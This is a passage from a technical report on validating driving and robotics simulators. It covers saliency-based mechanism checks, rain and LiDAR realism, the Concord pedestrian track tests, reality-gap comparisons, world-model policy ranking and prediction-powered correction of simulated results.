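Weak correlations could also mean that the maps are poor measurements. To check this, Safaei and colleagues trained two copies of the steering network on images with a small patch in the top left corner. In the first copy's training images, the brightness of the patch indicated the correct steering angle and the road did not. In the second copy's images, the patch was uninformative, so the network had to keep using the road.

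They then set the patch in 60 new images to match the original network's answers. Both copies agreed with the original equally well, scoring 0.66, so comparing outputs could not distinguish them, but comparing maps could. The first copy's map put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as expected by chance, compared with 0.7 times for the second copy's. The distance $D$ from the original network's map was also 2.1 times as large for the first copy as for the second.

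The method can therefore detect a changed mechanism that doesn't show in the outputs, but not very precisely. The patch covers 4.9% of the image, so at 3.5 times chance it received only about 17% of the map's total weight, even though this copy's outputs depended on almost nothing else. The test also compares different networks on the same image, whereas validation compares one network on two images. An equivalent test did not work for the other two networks.

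Comparison with a second method of locating decisive evidence gives more reason for caution. The distances from the two methods correlated at 0.87 for the drivable area, but at only 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines. A noisy measure correlates weakly with everything, so the most trustworthy results are those for the drivable area, where the two methods agree most. Those results also show little connection between outputs and evidence, which supports the main conclusion for that network.

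Training the generators to match decisive evidence did not help. None of the nine generators with additional goals produced significantly smaller distances than the basic generator, although the 2025 paper had reported improvements with a lighter adjustment method. The three generators trained with the steering network produced visibly failed images.

The study also expresses the evidence in words. A separate network, Mask2Former, labels each part of the scene as road, pole, person and so on, and the method averages the decisive evidence within each category. On average, poles, vegetation and traffic lights mattered less in the synthetic images than in the photographs. Engineers can act on these category averages more easily than on a map, but the averages rely on another perception system whose labels may be wrong. Mask2Former uses the Cityscapes categories, which have no separate category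 for wheelchair users. The results for riders and people are also noisy because they fill only a few of the 256 squares.

Safaei and colleagues restrict their claims to these pairs, generators and networks. They recommend using the measure to flag or reject simulated evidence, but not to certify it, because a small $D$ removes only one of several concerns.

### Rain from a sprinkler

Instruments can measure some physical properties of a scene without a neural network. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies one example, rain, on a test track where overhead nozzles produce it. The nozzles spray real water, but the result is still a simulation of natural rain and needs validating like other simulations.

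Test reports usually state the nominal rain intensity, which is the setting on the machine. Xia and colleagues cite measurements from a German facility where settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres per hour produced measured intensities of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. Even when the amount of water is right, the drops can differ from those in natural rain. In natural rain, larger drops fall faster, while the nozzles also produced many small, slow ones.

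The group measured the rain at 45 points in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long, using an instrument that derives each drop's size and speed from the way it dims a laser beam. For each point, this gives an intensity $R_i$ and a table that counts drops by size and speed. The group compared the table with tables of natural rain of similar intensity, drawn from more than 10,000 one-minute samples collected over a year in Zhengzhou, China. The result is a realism score $w_i$. The equivalent rainfall along a path through the area is the average intensity weighted by realism:

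$$\hat R = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose a path has two points, one with rainfall of 10 millimetres per hour and a realism of 0.6, and the other with 16 millimetres per hour and a realism of 0.2. The plain average is 13 millimetres per hour, but the equivalent rainfall is 11.5 because each point is weighted by its realism.

The group also calculated an uncertainty range from the variation along the path. It widened this range if the drops were unrealistic, or if laser readings from a dummy 20 metres away differed from those in 728 recordings made in natural rain. The table gives the results in millimetres per hour for six paths, all with the machine set to "drizzle".

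| Path | Plain average | Equivalent rainfall | Realism of drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.40 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.8 | 13.19 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.2 | 13.03 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.54 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.4 | 5.48 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.28 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

At one machine setting, equivalent rainfall ranged from about 5 to 13 millimetres per hour within a strip narrower than a traffic lane. Xia and colleagues recommend paths IV and VI, which combine small uncertainties with moderate realism. The drops on path V are the most like natural rain, but the scanner recorded far more points on the dummy there than in comparable natural rain. Conventional measures of uniformity also favour paths IV and VI, so the new method adds detail but leads to the same choice.

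"Equivalent" is too strong a word for what the calculation shows. Weighting the average doesn't make the drops on path IV more like natural rain, and ±0.31 doesn't limit how differently a camera might respond to them. The laser readings can't serve as an independent check, because the group used them to set the uncertainty. The experiment covers one setting at one facility, and the natural rain never exceeded 20 millimetres per hour. Still, anyone with the same instrument can repeat the measurement and dispute the result without first agreeing on what a rainy image looks like.

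The same approach works for parts of a software simulator. In *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density*, Degenstein, Spengler and colleagues (2026) counted how many laser points hit a pedestrian and a vehicle at each distance, first with a real scanner and then in CARLA. Their score is 1 minus the average relative error. Copying the number of beams and the field of view from the scanner's datasheet gave only 0.213 for the pedestrian, because CARLA spaces the beams evenly, while the real scanner concentrates most of them near the horizon. Entering the real beam angles raised the score to 0.559, which is still an average error of 44%, compared with 29% for the vehicle. The group attributes some of the difference to the shape of the simulated pedestrian, and measuring the beam angles doesn't account for how much real people vary in shape.

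### Scenes without a pair

Comparison with real data can quickly show that a simulator is wrong. Chen and Kuo found that the simulated intersections contained no walking pedestrians and that the cars at one of them were too small, which also showed them what to correct. Corrections of such systematic differences typically kept a quarter to three quarters of their benefit on the test scans, while choices that fitted a few objects in the validation data did not carry over to those scans.

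Pairs of real and simulated data can also help validate a simulator slightly beyond the recordings used to build it. *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) reconstructed scenes from a car's front camera alone, rendered the view from the front-left camera, and compared detections in those renderings with detections in the front-left camera's real images. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* also renders viewpoints that no camera recorded, so there are no real images to compare those renderings with.

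Rare pedestrians pose the same problem. If no camera has recorded a wheelchair user crossing in snow, the simulated scene has no real counterpart. Engineers can stage and record the scene on a test track, but only after somebody has thought of it. In a 2025 paper, Safaei and colleagues recommend strict pairing for copies of recorded scenes, not for tests in which engineers add a hazard or change the weather. Yet such tests are a main reason for using a simulator. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao had not tested whether results from paired scenes also hold for scenes without recordings, which they call a crucial assumption.

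The 96 pairs in the mechanism study come from only three drives, so they are narrower evidence than 96 independent pairs would be. Even if every pair had matched and the drives had been a random sample, the share of drives that don't match could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

### Residual assurance

Paired validation shows that a simulator reproduced particular recorded scenes to within a chosen tolerance on one measure of similarity. For comparisons at any level beyond appearance, it shows this only for the network used. Extending the result to nearby scenes assumes, without proof, that the simulator's errors change little between them. Paired validation doesn't show whether the simulator can accurately reproduce kinds of pedestrian that nobody has recorded.

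The mechanism study shows, for 96 pairs, that similar outputs are a poor sign that a network relied on similar evidence. This result is firmest for the drivable-area network, and it assumes that the maps show what the network relied on. None of the study's three networks detects pedestrians. The rainfall study shows which natural intensity each path most resembles under one sprinkler setting, assuming that drop size and speed capture what matters to the sensors.

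## Comparing test results in simulation and on the road

Engineers can skip the comparison of images and evidence and compare test results instead. If a car that fails in simulation also fails on the road, and one that passes also passes, the simulator has earned some trust, whatever its images look like. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a study of simulated tests for robots, takes this view. Its main measure of a simulator is the correlation between real and simulated success rates across a set of policies, which are the programs that control a robot:

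$$\rho = \operatorname{Corr}\big(S^{\text{real}}(\pi),\ S^{\text{sim}}(\pi)\big)$$

where $S(\pi)$ is the success rate of policy $\pi$. For judging policies, *GigaWorld-1* found that short-term visual realism matters less than whether the simulated world stays consistent over long runs and responds correctly to the robot's commands.

Carmakers have a strong incentive to make simulated testing work. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that showing a car's fatality rate is comparable to a human driver's would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road.

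### A hesitating pedestrian

An early experiment, reported in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), tested the idea with a full-size car. The scenario was written in Scenic, a programming language in which some details of a scene are fixed and others vary within a range. A car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and then walks on. The scenario varies when she starts, how far she walks before hesitating, and how long she hesitates. She always walks in a straight line at 1 metre per second.

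The requirement is that the centres of the car and the pedestrian stay more than 2.5 metres apart:

$$G(\text{dist} > 2.5\ \text{m})$$

where $G$ means "at every moment". The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so a violation in front of the car is a near miss at best. A violation at the side can leave more than a metre of space.

The simulator contained a detailed copy of a test site in Concord, California. The group drew 1,294 random combinations of the three settings and ran each with Apollo, an open-source driving system. About 2% of the runs violated the requirement. The group chose seven tests to repeat at the real site, using a car running Apollo and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. Two of the seven were unsafe in simulation, three were safe but had settings close to unsafe ones, and two were safe by a wide margin. Some other simulated failures were too hard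 to reproduce with the track equipment. Eight people took half a day to set up and another half day to do about 25 runs.

| Result in simulation | Tests | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe settings | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe by a wide margin | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Track results matched the simulator's in 62.5% of the runs for unsafe tests and 93.3% of the runs for safe ones. In one of the five unsafe runs that the simulator had predicted, the car hit the dummy.

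The simulator was clearly useful for choosing tests. If its results were unrelated to those on the track, a split this uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, assuming independent runs. But the samples are small, so the 95% interval for the 62.5% is wide, from about 24% to 91% under the same assumption.

Despite the 93.3%, most of the real failures could be among the tests that the car passed in simulation, because it passed so many more than it failed. About 26 of the 1,294 tests were unsafe in simulation. If 62.5% of those were also unsafe on the track, that would be 16 real failures. If only 2% of the other 1,268 were unsafe on the track, that would be another 25. The experiment can't rule this out, since the group repeated only five of those 1,268 tests and didn't choose them at random.

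### Why the results disagreed

Part of the disagreement is due to chance. One of the tests that failed in simulation was unsafe in two of its four track runs. Even a simulator that reproduced these odds exactly would agree with a single track run only half the time. In another test, the smallest distance between the car and the dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. To account for this variation, engineers would have to run each test many times in simulation and on the track, and compare how often the car fails.

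The track equipment also added errors because it could not start the dummy automatically, so someone started it by hand when a timer ran out. Fremont and colleagues list other possible causes, including errors in the car's starting position, fewer laser points in the simulated scans, inaccurate physics, and differences between the computers running Apollo.

To separate some of these causes, they measured what had happened in four track runs and simulated each run five times with the measured settings. The paths still differed. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator modelled a slight slope incorrectly. On a measure that gives a metre and a second equal weight, the largest deviation between real and simulated paths averaged 5 to 11, compared with 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. The group concludes that the simulator was not accurate enough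 to support guarantees about the real car without other evidence.

Recordings from the track also suggest why the car failed. In four of the six unsafe runs, Apollo kept switching between waiting for the pedestrian dummy and going ahead of it. In one, it wrongly predicted that the dummy would walk around the car. In the run that ended in the collision, it failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. This diagnosis covers only the track runs, so a test could have failed in simulation for one reason and on the track for another. That matters for a claim about perception, because a planning error in simulation is no evidence that the simulator reproduces what makes a pedestrian hard to detect.

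### Replacing the simulation piece by piece

Engineers can find out which part of a simulation causes a disagreement by replacing one part at a time with the real thing. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* compared four kinds of test:

- In software simulation, the car and everything it senses are virtual.
- In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives, but it receives simulated sensor data.
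- In mixed reality, a real car drives with real sensor data into which a program has inserted virtual objects.
- In real-world testing, nothing is virtual.

The car was a small model with a camera and a depth sensor, driving on indoor tracks with obstacles. The researchers tried two driving systems. One is a single network, trained on real recordings, that turns camera images into driving commands. The other is a modular system that locates obstacles in the depth data and then plans a path around them. They compared the car's paths, how much of the track it completed, and how often it hit something or left the road. The table shows the share of runs that failed.

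| Driving system | Track | Real world | Software simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | Hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Single network | Unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular | Hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

On an easy track, neither system failed in any kind of test, and the modular system also had no failures in the unfamiliar room.

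Someone who relied on software simulation would have rejected the single network for the hard track, where it works, and approved it for the unfamiliar room, where it fails every time.

The researchers traced the modular system's failures on the real car to its perception. When they gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, so that it no longer depended on the sensors, all eight real runs succeeded, as did all eight simulated ones. The average difference between real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25. The simulation had hidden this problem because its depth data were too clean.

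Each kind of test differs from real driving in a different way. Software simulation gets both movement and perception wrong. When turning left, the simulated car drove in a circle with a radius 45% smaller than the real car's. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing almost eliminates errors in movement because it uses a real car, but the sensor data are still simulated. Mixed reality came closest to the real results, but its inserted objects were not always in the right place. With two obstacles 1.6 metres away, the outlines of the real and inserted objects shared only 29% of their combined area.

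For pedestrians, that last gap matters most. Mixed reality inserts simulated pedestrians into a real street, so it still leaves out wheelchair users whom the simulator can't draw. The researchers also acknowledge that the small car, simple tracks and unrealistic graphics may have exaggerated the differences. The runs in each row of the table repeat a single layout, so they are weak evidence about other layouts.

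### What driving companies trust simulation to show

People who test self-driving cars make a similar distinction. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries. The practitioners use simulation to run large numbers of tests and to test situations that are rare or dangerous. They judge a simulator by what it is used to test. One that is adequate for testing how a car plans its route or controls its speed may be unsuitable for testing perception, sensor effects or hardware timing.

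Two of the interviewees said that conditions such as lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are expensive or difficult to reproduce in simulation. Another said it is hard to judge whether simulated images and laser scans are realistic. The practitioners therefore trust simulation least for perception, the part of the car that the specification gap concerns.

According to one interviewee, engineers often compress or convert a network so that it runs on the car's computer, and the converted network can behave differently from the original. This problem is unrelated to simulated images, and it would also affect formal verification, because a proof about the original network does not cover the converted version in the car.

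None of the nine reported an established method for deciding when a set of scenarios is complete or realistic enough. Instead, they combine requirements, measurements, mileage and engineering experience. The results may not represent the industry, since Song and colleagues found seven of the nine through existing contacts and relied on participants' accounts of their own work. Still, if a reliable method existed, at least one of them would probably have mentioned it.

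### Ranking robots in a generated world

Simulated and real test results have agreed best so far for robots that handle household objects, and when averaged over many tests. In *WorldGym*, by Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, robot policies act inside a video generator. The policy receives a real photograph of the starting position and chooses a movement, the generator draws what happens next, and the policy responds to the new images. At the end, an AI model that can interpret images judges whether the robot completed its task.

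Paper Notes' *WorldGym*, a summary of the study, gives these success rates for three policies on 17 tasks, with ten trials per task:

| Policy | Real robot | Generated world |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Octo | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| OpenVLA | 70.6% | 67.4% |

The averages differ by only about three percentage points, and the ranking is the same. For individual tasks, the correlation between real and generated success was 0.78, so the generated results account for about 61% of the variation in the real ones. The errors on individual tasks partly cancel out in the averages.

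The ranking is also an easier test than it looks. OpenVLA is so much better than the other two that even a crude simulator might rank it first. In the real-world tests, RT-1-X and Octo differed by two and a half trials out of 170, which could easily be chance.

Newer papers report higher correlations. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* compared eight policies over 4,188 generated runs and found a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard based on real robots. *RoboWorld* (2026) found that the correlation with the same leaderboard rises with the number and variety of trials. These results support using such systems to choose between policies, but they don't show that any single generated trial ends the way the real one would.

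The remaining errors also tend to make robots look better than they are. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both generators tested made tasks easier than in reality, including the one with the better correlation. An earlier version of the WorldGym work, *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* by Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), found that the generator overestimated success when a policy moved in ways unlike the training data. The automatic judge can add to the overestimate. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) checked one on recordings of 24 real successes and 24 real failures. The judge made six mistakes, all of them failures that it labeled as successes. For a car, such errors would create false confidence.

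### Correcting many simulated tests with a few real ones

If engineers know how often a simulator is wrong, they can correct for it. They draw scenarios at random, simulate all of them, and repeat a random few in reality. Let $f_i$ be the simulated result of scenario $i$ (1 for safe, 0 for unsafe) and $Y_i$ the real one. With $n$ scenarios tested both ways and $N$ tested only in simulation, the estimated share of safe results is

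$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(Y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the simulator's estimate, and the second corrects it by the average error in the paired tests. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

Suppose a car is safe in 95% of 2,000 simulated scenarios, and engineers test another 100 both in simulation and on a track, with these results:

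| | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe in simulation** | 88 | 6 |
| **Unsafe in simulation** | 1 | 5 |

The car was safe 94 times in simulation but 89 times on the track, so the simulator overestimates safety by five percentage points. The corrected estimate is 95% − 5% = 90%, with a margin of error of about 5.2 points at 95% confidence. The 100 track tests alone give an estimate of 89%, with a margin of about 6.1 points. To get the smaller margin without simulation, engineers would need about 140 track tests.

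A million simulated scenarios would shrink the margin only to 5.1 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried the method on a robot arm. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They then estimated how well one policy, trained only to pick up a tomato, would handle other objects. With 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval for its average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which reduced the number of real trials needed by more than a quarter.

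The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. For the tomato policy, the correlation between paired results was 0.72. For a different policy it was 0.59, and the saving was just over 20%. When the group limited that second policy to three easy starting positions, the correlation fell to about zero. In that case the method still gives a valid interval, but it is no narrower than the interval from real trials alone.

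Validity requires that all scenarios come from the same distribution. The experiment met this condition only approximately, because the additional simulated objects came from online collections of 3D models. Badithela and colleagues removed simulated objects that had no counterpart among the real ones.

Other researchers have since adopted the approach. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same correction to delicate robot tasks. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, describe a version that stays valid even if engineers check the result after every real test and stop whenever they like. Stopping early would save track time.

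The correction works for averages but not for rare failures. Even if all 100 pairs had agreed, the simulator could still be wrong in up to 3% of scenarios, by the $3/n$ rule. Ruling out errors as rare as one in a million would take so many paired tests that engineers would hardly need the simulator.

### From tried scenarios to untried ones

The seven track tests at the Concord site were not a random sample, so their agreement rates can't be generalized to the rest of the 1,294, let alone to other intersections.

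Agreement between simulated and real results for one driving system doesn't carry over to another either. On the hard indoor track, the same software simulation underestimated the single network's performance and overestimated the modular system's. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video generators, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may give misleading results for a policy that gets into new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation. A company that retrains its detector may therefore have to repeat some of the paired tests.

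Many engineers look for failures in simulation and then try to reproduce them on a track. This exposes false alarms, but it can't expose failures that never occurred in simulation, including those in scenarios the simulator can't depict. Suppose a car fails in 50 situations on the road. In simulation, it fails in 30 of them and passes in five, and the simulator can't depict the other 15 because they involve wheelchairs. If engineers repeat the 30 simulated failures on a track, all 30 recur, so the agreement is 100% even though the simulator missed 40% of the real failures.

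Fremont and colleagues avoided part of this problem by also repeating on the road tests that were safe in simulation, and one of those runs was unsafe. Repeating safe tests could have revealed some of the five failures that the simulator depicts inaccurately, but none of the 15 with wheelchairs, because a Scenic program for a walking pedestrian has no setting for a wheelchair.

Engineers could instead draw pedestrians at random from real road recordings and build a simulated copy of each, much as Badithela and colleagues did with their toys. If the sample included a wheelchair user, they would have to build her too, and would discover that the simulator had no model for her. But they would miss this gap if the sample didn't include her, and the real-world test in each pair would need a dummy instead of a person.

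### Residual assurance

Comparing test results shows how often a simulator's results matched those on the road for the particular driving systems and scenarios that engineers tested both ways. The Concord experiment covered one car, one intersection, one kind of dummy and seven tests. Applying the agreement rates to other scenarios means assuming, without proof, that the simulator's errors are similar there.

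If engineers choose the paired tests at random, they can also calculate a confidence interval for how often the real system succeeds, and this interval is valid even if the simulator is poor. It applies to scenarios drawn from the same distribution as the tests. To apply it to pedestrians on the road, engineers must assume, without proof, that this distribution matches the road and that the car reacts to dummies as it would to people. The interval is for an average success rate, so the car could still fail every time it meets a member of a small group.
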